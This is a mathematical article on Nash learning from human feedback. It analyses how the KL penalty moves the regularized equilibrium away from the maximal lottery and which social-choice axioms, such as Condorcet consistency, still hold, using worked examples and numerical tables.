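# Which social-choice axioms survive KL regularization in Nash preference learning

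## What are the preference game, the maximal lottery and the KL penalty?

Nash learning from human feedback trains a language model on people's judgements about which of two answers is better. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) proposed it as an alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard way of steering a model after pretraining. RLHF reduces the comparisons to one score per answer, the reward, and trains the model to earn high rewards. In Nash learning, the developer instead trains a preference model, which takes a prompt and two answers and estimates how likely a random person is to prefer the first. The developer then looks for a policy, meaning a probability distribution over answers, that no other policy beats on average. Such a policy is a Nash equilibrium of a two-player game.

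Voting theorists already knew this equilibrium, usually called the maximal lottery. Machine learning researchers also call it the von Neumann winner. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (Brandl, Brandt and Seedig, 2015) recounts that Kreweras considered it in 1965, Fishburn studied it in more detail in 1984, and economists, mathematicians, political scientists and computer scientists have each rediscovered it since. It offers unusually strong guarantees for a voting rule: it picks the candidate who beats every rival head to head, if there is one, and nobody can skew the result by adding copies of one candidate to the ballot.

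Practical versions of Nash learning add a KL penalty, which the voting rule lacks, for moving away from the model that training started from. The penalty changes the game and therefore its equilibrium, so a guarantee that holds for the old equilibrium may fail for the new one.

### From rankings to a game

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a prompt asks for a favourite colour and there are three possible responses. Ana ranks red first, then blue, then green. Bob's order is green, red, blue, and Carla's is blue, green, red. Ana and Bob prefer red to blue, Ana and Carla prefer blue to green, and Bob and Carla prefer green to red. Each person's ranking is consistent, but the majority preferences form a cycle, known as a majority cycle. This is Condorcet's paradox.

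The preference matrix P records all of this. The entry P(y, z) is the share of annotators who prefer response y to response z.

| P(y, z) | z = red | z = blue | z = green |
|---|---|---|---|
| y = red | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| y = blue | 1/3 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| y = green | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

Opposite entries add up to 1, and each response ties with itself. Subtracting 1/2 from every entry gives the margin M(y, z), which lies between −1/2 and 1/2. Red beats blue by a margin of 1/6 and loses to green by the same amount.

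No single score per response can reproduce this table, since red would need a higher score than blue, blue than green, and green than red. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) proves more generally that, if no pair of responses ties, a reward can match the majority's preferences if and only if those preferences contain no cycle. Munos and colleagues analyze a reward fitted to the pooled preferences of three types of people, which do form a cycle. The first type makes up 1/3 − ε of the population and the other two 1/3 + ε/2 each. Fully optimizing the reward puts all the probability on one response for any small positive ε, and on a different response for any small negative ε. The Nash equilibrium stays close to an even three-way split in both cases, with probabilities of 1/3 + ε/2, 1/3 + ε/2 and 1/3 − ε.

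The game itself is simple. Two players each choose a policy, π and π′. Draw a response y from π and a response z from π′, and ask a random annotator which is better. The first player's payoff is the chance that y wins:

P(π ≻ π′) = Σ π(y) P(y, z) π′(z), summing over all y and z.

The second player gets the remainder. Taking 1/2 off both payoffs turns this into a zero-sum game with payoff matrix M. The game is also symmetric, because both players have the same options and swapping their roles only flips the sign. Von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 guarantees an equilibrium, and symmetry fixes its value at zero: if one player could secure a positive average margin, so could the other, and they cannot both win. An equilibrium policy π therefore satisfies

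Σ π(y) M(y, z) ≥ 0 for every response z, summing over y.

Checking single responses z is enough, because any rival policy is a mixture of them. A policy that meets this condition is, by definition, a maximal lottery.

When three responses form a cycle, the solution has a simple formula. Suppose a beats b by a margin u, b beats c by v, and c beats a by w. The probabilities of a, b and c are then in the proportions v : w : u, so each response's weight is proportional to the margin between the other two. Against a, for instance, b loses by u and c wins by w, so the weighted sum is −wu + uw = 0. In the colour example all three margins are equal, so each colour gets 1/3.

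The maximal lottery is uneven when the margins are uneven. *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences* (Brandl and Brandt, 2017) gives an example in which 100 delegates choose among four budget proposals. Twenty-five delegates rank them A, B, C, D; twenty rank them B, A, C, D; forty-five C, A, D, B; and ten D, B, C, A. A beats B by 0.20, B beats C by 0.05 and C beats A by 0.05. The maximal lottery gives 1/6 to A, 1/6 to B and 2/3 to C. C's large share comes from A's wide margin over B, a contest that doesn't involve C. D gets nothing, even though it narrowly beats B, because A and C both beat D by 0.40.

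A learned preference model may not correspond to any set of rankings. *Stochastic Choice and Dynamics based on Pairwise Comparisons* (Brandt, 2022) uses a matrix in which a always beats b, b beats c with probability 2/3, and c beats a with probability 5/6. Each consistent ranking agrees with at most two of these three comparisons, so in any population of people with consistent rankings the three probabilities would add up to at most 2. Here they add up to 2.5. The game is still well defined, and the formula above gives the lottery that Brandt reports, with probabilities 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2 for a, b and c. The same mismatch can arise in Nash learning, where a neural network supplies the matrix and nothing in the method forces its outputs to fit a population of people with consistent rankings.

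Ties can produce several maximal lotteries. If two responses split the annotators evenly, every mixture of the two is maximal. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited* (Brandl and Brandt, 2026) notes that the maximal lottery is unique when the number of annotators is odd and their rankings are strict.

### The penalty

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL, measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. For a policy π and a reference policy μ,

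KL(π‖μ) = Σ π(y) log(π(y)/μ(y)), summing over all responses y.

The KL divergence of π from μ is the average, over responses drawn from π, of the natural logarithm of how many times likelier each response is under π than under μ. It is zero when the two policies are identical and positive otherwise. It is infinite if π uses a response that μ never produces, so μ is usually assumed to give every response a nonzero probability.

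If μ assigns equal probability to the four budget proposals, the maximal lottery above has a divergence of about 0.52, and choosing C every time has a divergence of log 4, about 1.39. In general, putting all the probability on a response y gives a divergence of log(1/μ(y)). For a response that the reference policy gives one time in a thousand, that is about 6.9. With a penalty weight of 0.1, the penalty is about 0.69, which is more than the largest margin by which any response can win.

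Munos and colleagues build this cost into the game. With a weight τ, the regularization strength, the first player's payoff becomes

Pτ(π ≻ π′) = P(π ≻ π′) − τ KL(π‖μ) + τ KL(π′‖μ).

The first KL term penalizes the player for diverging from μ. The second adds the rival's penalty to the player's payoff, which keeps the sum of the two payoffs at 1. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, explains that each player in effect maximizes the chance of winning minus τ times their own divergence, since neither controls the rival's divergence.

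Munos and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. First, the preference model is trained on responses that some policy generated, and its estimates are likely to be better for similar responses than for unfamiliar ones. If that policy serves as μ, the penalty keeps training where the estimates are good. Second, a developer may have a policy that is known to be safe and want the new one to stay near it. In practice μ is usually the supervised fine-tuned model, which was trained on example answers and is the starting point for preference training. Neither reason concerns how to settle disagreement among annotators, but the penalty affects how the game settles it, because the outcome now depends on μ and τ as well as on the matrix.

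The KL penalty simplifies the game by giving it exactly one equilibrium, even when the matrix has ties. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) attributes this to the KL term, which makes each player's payoff strictly concave in their own policy. The paper identifies this equilibrium with the quantal response equilibrium, a standard model of players who choose better options more often but not always.

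The KL penalty also makes the scale of the margins matter. Voting theorists usually define the margin as P(y, z) − P(z, y), which is twice M. This factor of two doesn't affect the equilibrium of the unpenalized game, but in the penalized game, doubling every margin has the same effect on the equilibrium as halving τ. A value of τ therefore means little without the scale of the margins.

### The axioms

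Social choice theorists compare voting rules by the axioms they satisfy. Two of the axioms below concern groups of similar responses. A component is a group of responses that all have the same margin against any given response outside the group. Several paraphrases of one answer might form a component. Exact clones are members of a component that also tie with each other.

| Axiom | What it requires | Example |
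|---|---|---|
| Condorcet consistency | A response that a majority prefers to each other response gets probability 1. | Three annotators rank blue, red, green and two rank red, green, blue. Blue gets everything. |
| Clone consistency | Adding a clone of one response leaves the probability of every other response alone. | Red, blue and green have 1/3 each. After a second, identical green joins the list, red and blue still have 1/3 each. |
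| Composition consistency | A component's total probability does not depend on comparisons inside it, and the split inside it is what the rule would choose there alone. | Most annotators come to prefer one green to the other. The greens keep their joint 1/3, and the rule divides it as if they were the only two responses. |
| Population consistency | A lottery that two separate electorates both choose is also a choice of the merged electorate. | Two groups each arrive at half A and half B, and so does their union. |
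| Pareto efficiency | A response gets probability 0 if there is another response that every annotator prefers to it. | All five annotators in the first row prefer red to green, so green gets nothing. |
| Neutrality | Renaming the responses renames the outcome and changes nothing else. | Swap the words "red" and "blue" in every ranking, and their probabilities swap. |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | The choice between two responses depends only on how annotators compare those two. | Blue stays ahead of red whether or not green is on the list. |

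The maximal lottery satisfies the first four axioms, and Brandl and Brandt show in their 2026 note that it is the only probabilistic voting rule that satisfies both population consistency and composition consistency. It also satisfies the next two. Fishburn observed the Pareto property in 1984, and neutrality follows because the lottery depends only on the matrix.

Condorcet consistency has a short proof. Suppose a response c is a Condorcet winner, meaning that it beats every other response. Any policy that gives c less than probability 1 ties against c when it draws c and loses on average when it draws anything else, so it loses overall and cannot be an equilibrium. The only equilibrium is therefore the policy that always answers c. Liu and colleagues prove this for Nash learning without the penalty, assuming no ties. They also prove the converse, that if the equilibrium is a single response,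 that response is a Condorcet winner. The equilibrium can be a single response even when the preference matrix contains a cycle. In one of their examples, three responses beat each other in a circle, but a fourth beats each of them with 51 to 53 per cent support and is the equilibrium.

RLHF fails the same test on the example in the table's first row. Halpern and colleagues explain that, with unlimited data and no constraint on the reward, the reward ranks responses by how often they beat a randomly drawn candidate, which is Borda's voting rule. Across the five annotators, red wins seven pairwise comparisons, blue six and green two. RLHF therefore ranks red first, although three of the five annotators rank blue first.

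Researchers disagree about how often a Condorcet winner exists. Brandl and colleagues cite strong evidence that most real elections have one. Liu and colleagues reach nearly the opposite conclusion for language models. In their model, annotators draw rankings at random, with some responses more popular than others, and the probability of a Condorcet winner approaches zero as the number of responses n grows. With three annotators, it falls roughly as 1/√n. But their theorem assumes that no response is more than a fixed number of times as popular as another, whereas most strings of text are gibberish that hardly anyone would choose. The chance that a given prompt has a Condorcet winner probably depends on how many serious answers it has, so a rule for aggregating feedback has to handle prompts with and without a winner.

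Independence of irrelevant alternatives is hard to apply to a lottery, because a lottery does not simply choose between two responses. In their 2017 paper, Brandl and Brandt apply the axiom to the group's preferences between lotteries: how the group compares two mixtures of A and B may depend only on how its members compare those mixtures. The group preference behind the maximal lottery satisfies this version. They also show that withdrawing D from the budget example does not change the chosen lottery. The maximal lottery fails a stricter version, which requires the ratio of A's probability to B's to stay fixed whatever else is on the list. In their example, 70 of 100 delegates prefer A to B, so A gets probability 1 when only those two are listed. When C is also listed, A and B get 1/6 each.

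Strategyproofness requires that no annotator can get a better outcome by misreporting their preferences. The maximal lottery is not strategyproof in general.

### Two games, one set of guarantees

Papers on Nash learning often treat its solution as the maximal lottery and credit it with the maximal lottery's properties. Maura-Rivero and colleagues base this on a theorem about the objective without KL terms. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) also equates the two in passing. Liu and colleagues, by contrast, acknowledge the KL terms, then study the case where their weight goes to zero. Halpern and colleagues equate the two solutions only for a fixed prompt, finitely many responses and no regularization, and they note that deployed Nash learning does use regularization. *Aggregation Rules Induced by KL-Regularised Preference Dynamics on Networks* (2026) defines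 the regularized policy separately from the maximal lottery.

Nash-MD, the algorithm that Munos and colleagues analyse, converges to the equilibrium of the penalized game, so longer training does not close the gap between that equilibrium and the maximal lottery. After T steps, the algorithm's divergence from the penalized equilibrium is at most 8/(τ²(T + 1)). With a tenth of the penalty, it therefore takes about a hundred times as many steps to guarantee the same bound. This is only an upper bound, and the algorithm may do better, but it suggests that using a very small τ to narrow the gap could take many more steps.

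Maura-Rivero and colleagues themselves raise a version of this worry about RLHF. They argue that a KL term leaves the trained model somewhere between the pretrained model, which has no alignment guarantees, and the policy that maximizes the reward. The same argument seems to apply to Nash learning with a KL term.

Some guarantees carry over once they are restated. Halpern and colleagues report a bound on how much average satisfaction the equilibrium can lose because it depends only on comparisons and not on how strongly people feel. The bound holds for every μ and every τ, provided the benchmark is the best policy that is no further from μ than the equilibrium is. *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026) cautions that regularization may change which axioms a rule can satisfy. It credits Korkmaz with proofs that the KL-regularized equilibrium keeps independence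 of irrelevant alternatives, population consistency, a modified form of Pareto efficiency and approximate strategyproofness. That list doesn't include Condorcet, clone or composition consistency, and the modified and approximate properties could be much weaker than the originals. Which of the maximal lottery's guarantees hold for the policy that training converges to, and how small does τ have to be?

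## How far does the penalty move the solution from the maximal lottery?

A short calculus derivation gives an equation for the regularized equilibrium. The equation rarely has a closed-form solution, but it yields an exact formula for how much any rival can win by. We can use that formula to work out what happens when τ is very small or very large.

### The equilibrium equation

Suppose the second player has settled on a policy π′. Write (Mπ′)(y) for the average margin by which response y beats a response drawn from π′:

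(Mπ′)(y) = Σ M(y, z) π′(z), summing over all z.

The first player then chooses π to maximize

Σ π(y) (Mπ′)(y) − τ KL(π‖μ), summing over all y.

At the best choice, shifting a little probability from one response to another gains nothing, so an extra bit of probability must be worth the same on every response. On response y it is worth (Mπ′)(y) − τ log(π(y)/μ(y)) − τ. Setting this equal to the same constant for all y and solving for π(y) gives the best reply:

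π(y) ∝ μ(y) exp((Mπ′)(y)/τ).

The sign ∝ means "equal up to a common factor", which makes the probabilities add up to 1. In equilibrium both players use the same policy, for a reason given below, so the equilibrium equation is

π(y) ∝ μ(y) exp((Mπ)(y)/τ).

Each response's equilibrium probability is its reference probability multiplied by the exponential of 1/τ times its average margin, then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* states the same condition for a policy's logits, the unnormalized log-probabilities that a language model outputs. Each response's equilibrium logit is its reference logit plus 1/τ times its win rate against the equilibrium policy.

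The margins on the right are measured against π itself, so π appears on both sides, which makes the formula difficult to use. On the right-hand side, π drops out when every margin is a difference of two scores, M(y, z) = s(y) − s(z). The rival's policy then shifts all the average margins equally, and the equilibrium is π(y) ∝ μ(y) exp(s(y)/τ). *Aggregation Rules Induced by KL-Regularised Preference Dynamics on Networks* points out that margins always have this form when there are only two responses. In the budget example, A beats B by 0.20. If A and B are the only proposals and τ is 0.1, the equilibrium odds of A against B are e², or about 7.4, times the reference odds.

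*A Theoretical Analysis of Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Ye, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) studies a version of the game whose payoff is the log-odds, rather than the probability, that one response beats another. Under the Bradley–Terry model, each response has a reward and the log-odds are differences in reward, so the game separates into two reward-maximization problems, each with a KL penalty. Its equilibrium is then the policy that RLHF would produce from the same reward, whatever the value of τ.

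An exponential is never zero, so the regularized equilibrium gives positive probability to every response that has positive probability under μ. The penalty causes this because it makes the benefit per unit of probability added to y grow without limit as π(y) approaches zero. Ye and colleagues consider it an advantage that the KL term keeps the policy random, since language models are themselves random generators. But this randomness is a problem for any voting axiom that requires a probability of exactly 0 or exactly 1, however small τ is, as long as it is above zero.

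Munos and colleagues proved that the equilibrium exists and is unique. Existence follows from Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, because the best reply changes continuously with the rival's policy. For uniqueness, if π and π′ both solve the equation, then log π(y) − log π′(y) equals (Mπ)(y)/τ − (Mπ′)(y)/τ plus a constant. Multiplying both sides by π(y) − π′(y) and summing over all responses turns the left side into KL(π‖π′) + KL(π′‖π). On the right, the constant drops out and leaves the margin of π − π′ against itself, which is zero because M(y, z) = −M(z, y). Both divergences are therefore zero, so π and π′ are the same policy.

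Applying this calculation to the two players' policies within one equilibrium also shows that the policies are identical. *Beyond Pessimism* (2026), which studies how to learn such games from a fixed dataset, relies on the same cancellation. The comparison terms sum to zero, so the argument depends only on the curvature of the KL terms.

The obvious way to find the equilibrium is to start with some policy and repeatedly replace it with its own best reply. According to *Aggregation Rules Induced by KL-Regularised Preference Dynamics on Networks*, this converges whenever τ exceeds 1/2, with the error shrinking by a factor of at least 2τ each round, but for smaller τ it can cycle forever. Practical algorithms take smaller steps. In each round, Nash-MD averages the current log-probabilities with those of μ, then adds a small multiple of each response's win rate against a blend of the current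 policy and μ. The share of μ in the blend shrinks with the step size, so as the step size goes to zero, the only policy the update leaves unchanged is the solution of the equilibrium equation.

*Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues, 2025) shows that Online IPO, a popular method that fits the log-probabilities by regression, makes the same updates on average as a policy playing against itself in the penalized game. These methods therefore all target the same π, though the choice of algorithm affects how fast and how reliably training reaches it.

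### How much can a rival win by?

Take logarithms in the equilibrium equation. For some constant C,

log(π(y)/μ(y)) = (Mπ)(y)/τ + C.

Now average both sides over responses drawn from π. The left side becomes KL(π‖μ). The average of (Mπ)(y) is the margin of π against itself, which is zero. So C is the divergence, and

log(π(y)/μ(y)) = (Mπ)(y)/τ + KL(π‖μ).

This identity holds for every response, so a response that loses to π by less than τ KL(π‖μ) is still more likely under π than under the reference policy μ.

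The penalty also sets a lower bound on each response's probability. No response loses by more than 1/2 and the divergence is never negative, so π(y) is at least μ(y) exp(−1/(2τ)). With τ = 0.1, even a response that every annotator ranks last keeps at least 1/148 of its reference probability. *Aggregation Rules Induced by KL-Regularised Preference Dynamics on Networks* proves a bound of μ(y) exp(−1/τ), which is much lower but also applies before training converges.

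Rearranging the identity shows how much any response can win by:

(Mπ)(y) = τ [log(π(y)/μ(y)) − KL(π‖μ)] ≤ τ [log(1/μ(y)) − KL(π‖μ)].

The inequality holds because π(y) is at most 1. The largest value of (Mπ)(y) is the exploitability of π, the largest margin by which any rival policy can beat π, and it is zero when π is a maximal lottery.

The closest published result comes from *Aggregation Rules Induced by KL-Regularised Preference Dynamics on Networks*. It considers a network of agents, each of which trains a policy with a penalty for leaving its own fixed reference while comparing its responses with those of its neighbours. The main theorem on this case says that any weighted average of the resulting policies is an approximate maximal lottery of the correspondingly weighted preferences. The approximation error has two parts, one from the penalties and one from the agents' disagreement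 with each other. If all agents share the same preferences, reference and penalty weight, the disagreement can be zero and their common policy is the regularized equilibrium of Nash learning. The theorem then says that no rival beats it by more than τ log(1/μ_min), where μ_min is the smallest probability that μ gives to any response. (The paper also treats references that move during training, which behave quite differently.)

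The bound derived from the identity is tighter than the uniform bound in two ways. It subtracts τ KL(π‖μ), and it applies to each response separately, so one very unlikely response doesn't weaken the bound for the rest. For example, a response that μ gives 30 per cent of the time can't beat the equilibrium by more than about 1.2τ. Because no margin exceeds 1/2, the uniform bound is informative only for small τ. If μ_min is one in a thousand, τ must be below about 0.07. A language model gives most whole responses probabilities far below one in a thousand, so τ would have to be smaller still.

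Even the tighter bound can be loose. When μ is uniform over the four budget proposals and τ is 0.1, solving the equilibrium equation numerically gives probabilities of about 0.41, 0.18, 0.40 and 0.01 for A, B, C and D. A does best against this policy, beating it by 0.021. The response-by-response bound allows 0.110 and the uniform bound allows 0.139. The gap between 0.021 and 0.110 comes from replacing π(y) with 1 in the inequality. A response could reach the bound only if the policy almost always chose it, but then it couldn't beat the policy by much.

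Some papers measure exploitability differently, which can mislead readers interested in the voting rule. Tiapkin and colleagues include the KL terms in the exploitability gap, so a rival policy is also penalized for moving away from μ. The regularized equilibrium then has a gap of exactly zero, and a reported gap near zero means that training has nearly solved the penalized game. The policy may still lose to a rival chosen without the penalty, by the amount just calculated.

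The identity says something about whole policies too. Averaging it over responses drawn from any policy q gives the margin by which q beats the equilibrium:

Σ q(y) (Mπ)(y) = τ [KL(q‖μ) − KL(π‖μ) − KL(q‖π)].

The last term can only reduce the right-hand side. So a rival can beat the equilibrium only if it is further from μ, and its margin is at most τ times the extra divergence. The equilibrium therefore has the defining property of a maximal lottery among policies that are no further from μ than it is.

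Setting q = μ shows that the equilibrium's margin over the reference policy is τ [KL(π‖μ) + KL(μ‖π)]. This is positive unless the two policies are identical, so the equilibrium beats or ties with the model that training started from. Since no margin exceeds 1/2, the sum of the two divergences is at most 1/(2τ). This bound limits how far the solution can move from μ, whatever annotators prefer.

### What happens as the penalty vanishes?

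As τ approaches zero, so does the exploitability bound. Any limit of the regularized equilibria therefore has zero exploitability, which makes it a maximal lottery. *DICE* (2026), a paper on coordinating several language models, similarly proves that in games with any number of players, limits of regularized equilibria are equilibria of the unregularized game.

When ties produce several maximal lotteries, something must select among them, and the formula for policies shows what does. Let q be a maximal lottery. It never loses, so the left-hand side is at least zero, and

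KL(q‖μ) ≥ KL(π‖μ) + KL(q‖π).

The equilibrium is therefore at least as close to μ, measured by KL(q‖μ), as every maximal lottery. This holds for every τ, so it also holds in the limit. The limit is itself a maximal lottery, so it must be the one closest to μ. Only one can be closest, because KL is strictly convex and a mixture of two equally close maximal lotteries would be closer still.

If μ is uniform, the closest maximal lottery is the most evenly spread one (the one with the greatest entropy). *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (2018), which uses such games to rank AI agents and the tasks that test them, selects the same solution for other reasons and proves that each game has exactly one equilibrium with the greatest entropy.

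The reference policy can thus affect the solution even when the penalty is close to zero. Suppose there are two responses and the annotators split evenly between them. All margins are zero, so the equilibrium is μ for every τ > 0 and remains μ in the limit as τ → 0. If μ gives one response a probability of 90 per cent, the trained policy does too. Every mixture of the two responses is a maximal lottery, so this violates no axiom about maximal lotteries, but the choice among them comes from the reference policy rather than the annotators. The problem doesn't arise when the maximal lottery is unique.

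The inequality also shows that a single round of penalized training brings the policy closer to the maximal lotteries than the reference was, unless the reference was already a maximal lottery. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) prove this as a lemma in *Magnetic Preference Optimization* and use it to build an algorithm that repeatedly makes the latest equilibrium the new reference. *Fast Policy Extragradient Methods for Competitive Games with Entropy Regularization* (2021) approximates the unregularized solution of games with uniform regularization more directly, by using a fast solver for the regularized game.

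The budget example suggests that τ must be small compared with the narrowest margins that matter. In that example, B beats C and C beats A by only 0.05.

| Penalty weight τ (μ uniform) | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.41 | 0.18 | 0.40 | 0.01 |
| 0.01 | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.65 | below 0.001 |
| limit as τ → 0 (maximal lottery) | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.67 | 0 |

At τ = 0.1, the most likely proposal is A, whereas the maximal lottery gives C a probability of two-thirds. At τ = 0.01, C is the most likely proposal, as it is in the maximal lottery, but A still has about a third more probability than the maximal lottery gives it.

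As τ decreases, D's probability falls roughly like exp(−0.325/τ), because D loses to the maximal lottery by 0.325, and it is practically zero by τ = 0.01. A, B and C all tie with the maximal lottery, and the errors in their probabilities shrink more slowly, in proportion to τ. Reducing the penalty therefore nearly eliminates clearly bad responses well before the probabilities of the good ones become accurate.

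### What happens under a heavy penalty?

At the other extreme, a large τ holds π so close to μ that the average margins against π are nearly the same as the margins against μ. Replace Mπ by Mμ in the equilibrium equation, and use the fact that exp(x) is about 1 + x when x is small. The margins average to zero under μ, so no rescaling is needed, and

π(y) ≈ μ(y) [1 + (Mμ)(y)/τ].

The error is of order 1/τ². *Aggregation Rules Induced by KL-Regularised Preference Dynamics on Networks* gives the same approximation in exponential form, for each agent in its network and for penalty weights above 1/2.

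(Mμ)(y) is the Borda score of y, meaning its average margin against a response drawn from the reference policy μ. When μ is uniform, this score ranks responses exactly as Borda's voting rule does. RLHF with unlimited data also ranks responses by their Borda score, so under a heavy penalty Nash learning and RLHF favour the same responses. The game-theoretic part of Nash learning depends on the opponent adapting, which a heavy penalty largely prevents.

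A leads in the budget example at τ = 0.1 because it has the highest score. With μ uniform, the scores are 0.1375 for A, 0.10 for C, −0.05 for B and −0.1875 for D. A beats B and D by wide margins and loses narrowly to C, so it does well against a random opponent but poorly against one that has learned to play C. The regularized equilibrium is near the Borda ranking when τ is large and shifts to the maximal lottery as τ falls, but at τ = 0.1 it has not yet made that shift.

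If μ isn't uniform, a response's score depends on which responses the starting model tends to produce, because beating a common response raises the score more than beating a rare one. The same response could therefore gain probability for one developer and lose it for another who uses the same annotators but a different starting model.

### A majority cycle from one limit to the other

The equilibrium doesn't always move steadily from μ to the maximal lottery as the penalty weakens. Suppose every annotator prefers a to b, b to c and c to a, so that each beats the next by 0.5. (Like Brandt's matrix, this one fits no population with consistent rankings, but it makes the arithmetic easy.) By symmetry, the maximal lottery gives each option probability 1/3. Let the reference policy μ be (0.443, 0.397, 0.160), so c starts out rare.

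At τ = 0.5 the equilibrium is (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). We can check this by computing each response's average margin against the policy. Response a beats b and loses to c, so its margin is 0.5 × (0.3 − 0.2) = 0.05. For b it is 0.5 × (0.2 − 0.5) = −0.15, and for c it is 0.5 × (0.5 − 0.3) = 0.10. Dividing by τ gives 0.1, −0.3 and 0.2. Multiplying the reference probabilities by the exponentials of these numbers gives about 0.490, 0.294 and 0.196. Dividing by their sum, about 0.979, gives back 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

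Solving the equation numerically at other values of τ gives the rest of the path.

| τ | a | b | c | Exploitability | KL(π‖μ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| very large (π = μ) | 0.443 | 0.397 | 0.160 | 0.118 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.485 | 0.342 | 0.173 | 0.084 | 0.006 |
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.200 | 0.100 | 0.021 |
| 0.2 | 0.459 | 0.266 | 0.275 | 0.096 | 0.059 |
| 0.1 | 0.402 | 0.281 | 0.317 | 0.060 | 0.080 |
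| 0.05 | 0.366 | 0.303 | 0.331 | 0.032 | 0.088 |
| approaching 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0 | 0.091 |

As the penalty loosens, the probability of a rises from 0.443 under μ to about 0.5, then falls to 1/3 under the maximal lottery. The initial rise therefore moves it away from the maximal lottery. Response a beats b, which is common under μ, and loses to c, which is rare, so a has the highest Borda score and gains the most at first. As a becomes more common, c does better because it beats a, and a loses its advantage as c catches up. The probability of b moves in the opposite direction, dropping below 1/3 and then recovering.

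Exploitability doesn't fall steadily as τ decreases either. It is 0.084 at τ = 1 and 0.100 at τ = 0.5, so a developer who halved the penalty would get a policy that loses by more to its best opponent. Exploitability is guaranteed to vanish in the limit as τ goes to 0, but the guarantee only gives an upper bound at each positive τ, so the actual value can rise along the way.

Whether a stronger penalty moves the equilibrium further from the maximal lottery here depends on how distance is measured. One natural measure is the amount of probability that must be moved to turn one policy into the other. By that measure, the equilibrium is 0.160 from the maximal lottery at τ = 1 and 0.167 at τ = 0.5, so the stronger penalty gives the closer policy. This differs from the description by Wang and colleagues, in which stronger regularization pushes the equilibrium further from the solution of the original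 game.

KL divergence supports their description, at least when the maximal lottery uses every response. Such a lottery q ties with every policy, so the formula for policies becomes an exact sum:

KL(q‖μ) = KL(π‖μ) + KL(q‖π).

At τ = 0.5, for instance, 0.091 = 0.021 + 0.070. As the equilibrium's divergence from the reference increases, its divergence from the maximal lottery decreases by the same amount.

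And the divergence from the reference always grows as the penalty weakens, in this example and in every other. Let π be the equilibrium for τ and π′ the equilibrium for a larger weight τ′. Use the formula for policies twice, once for the margin of π′ against π and once for the margin of π against π′. The two margins cancel, which leaves

(τ′ − τ) [KL(π‖μ) − KL(π′‖μ)] = τ KL(π′‖π) + τ′ KL(π‖π′).

The right-hand side is never negative, so π is at least as far from μ as π′ is. Lowering τ therefore never moves the policy closer to the starting model, but until τ is small compared with the margins, it doesn't reliably bring each response's probability closer to its value in the maximal lottery or make the policy harder to beat.

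## Does the regularized equilibrium still choose the Condorcet winner?

Not with certainty. Since the regularized equilibrium never gives any response probability 1, exact Condorcet consistency fails at every τ above zero.

The Condorcet winner can end up rarer than a response it beats, depending on τ, the margins and the reference policy. That failure could also be harmless, since few people would mind a Condorcet winner that appears 99.9 per cent of the time.

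### Two responses

Suppose there are only two responses, a and b, and a majority prefers a, so that M(a, b) is positive. With only two responses, as the last section noted, the rival's policy drops out of the equilibrium equation, because a's average margin always exceeds b's by M(a, b). Dividing the equation for a by the one for b gives

log(π(a)/π(b)) = log(μ(a)/μ(b)) + M(a, b)/τ,

or equivalently

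π(a) = logistic(log(μ(a)/μ(b)) + M(a, b)/τ),

where logistic(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)) converts log-odds into a probability. The reference policy supplies the starting log-odds, and the annotators add M(a, b)/τ to them. The majority's choice becomes the likelier response only when that addition outweighs the head start that μ gives to b.

If μ(a) = 0.01, b's head start is log 99, or about 4.6. A 60–40 majority for a has a margin of 0.1 over one half, so a overtakes b only when τ is below 0.1/4.6, or about 0.022. The table gives the equilibrium probability of a for three sizes of majority.

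| τ (μ(a) = 0.01) | 51–49 for a | 60–40 for a | 80–20 for a |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.011 | 0.027 | 0.169 |
| 0.05 | 0.012 | 0.069 | 0.803 |
| 0.02 | 0.016 | 0.600 | above 0.999 |
| 0.01 | 0.027 | 0.996 | above 0.999 |
| 0.001 | 0.996 | above 0.999 | above 0.999 |

With a 60–40 majority, the Condorcet winner's probability jumps from 7 per cent to almost 100 per cent when τ falls from 0.05 to 0.01. At τ = 0.01, the rule looks Condorcet consistent in tests on 60–40 majorities but fails badly on 51–49 ones.

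With two responses, the reference policy μ affects the equilibrium only through the ratio of their reference probabilities. If μ gives a and b the same probability, a leads at every τ, although with a 60–40 majority and τ = 0.1 it gets only 73 per cent of the probability. With three responses, the Condorcet winner can lose its lead even when μ is uniform.

### A uniform reference is not enough

In the five-annotator example that RLHF gets wrong, three annotators rank a (blue) first, b (red) second and c (green) third, and the other two rank them b, c, a. Response a is the Condorcet winner because it beats each of the others by 0.1. Response b beats c by 0.5 because all five annotators prefer b to c.

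Let μ be uniform. The average margin of a against π exceeds that of b by 0.1 − 0.5π(c), so a is more likely than b exactly when c has a probability below 0.2. Thus a and b can tie only at the policy (0.4, 0.4, 0.2). At that policy, b's average margin exceeds c's by 0.3 (0.06 against −0.24), and b is twice as likely as c. The equilibrium equation then gives 0.3/τ = ln 2, so τ ≈ 0.433. Since the equilibrium changes continuously with τ and the tie occurs only at this value, b is more likely than a at every τ above it.

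| τ (μ uniform) | a (Condorcet winner) | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| very large | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| 1 | 0.359 | 0.372 | 0.270 |
| 0.433 | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.200 |
| 0.2 | 0.493 | 0.395 | 0.111 |
| 0.1 | 0.643 | 0.306 | 0.051 |
| 0.05 | 0.828 | 0.146 | 0.026 |
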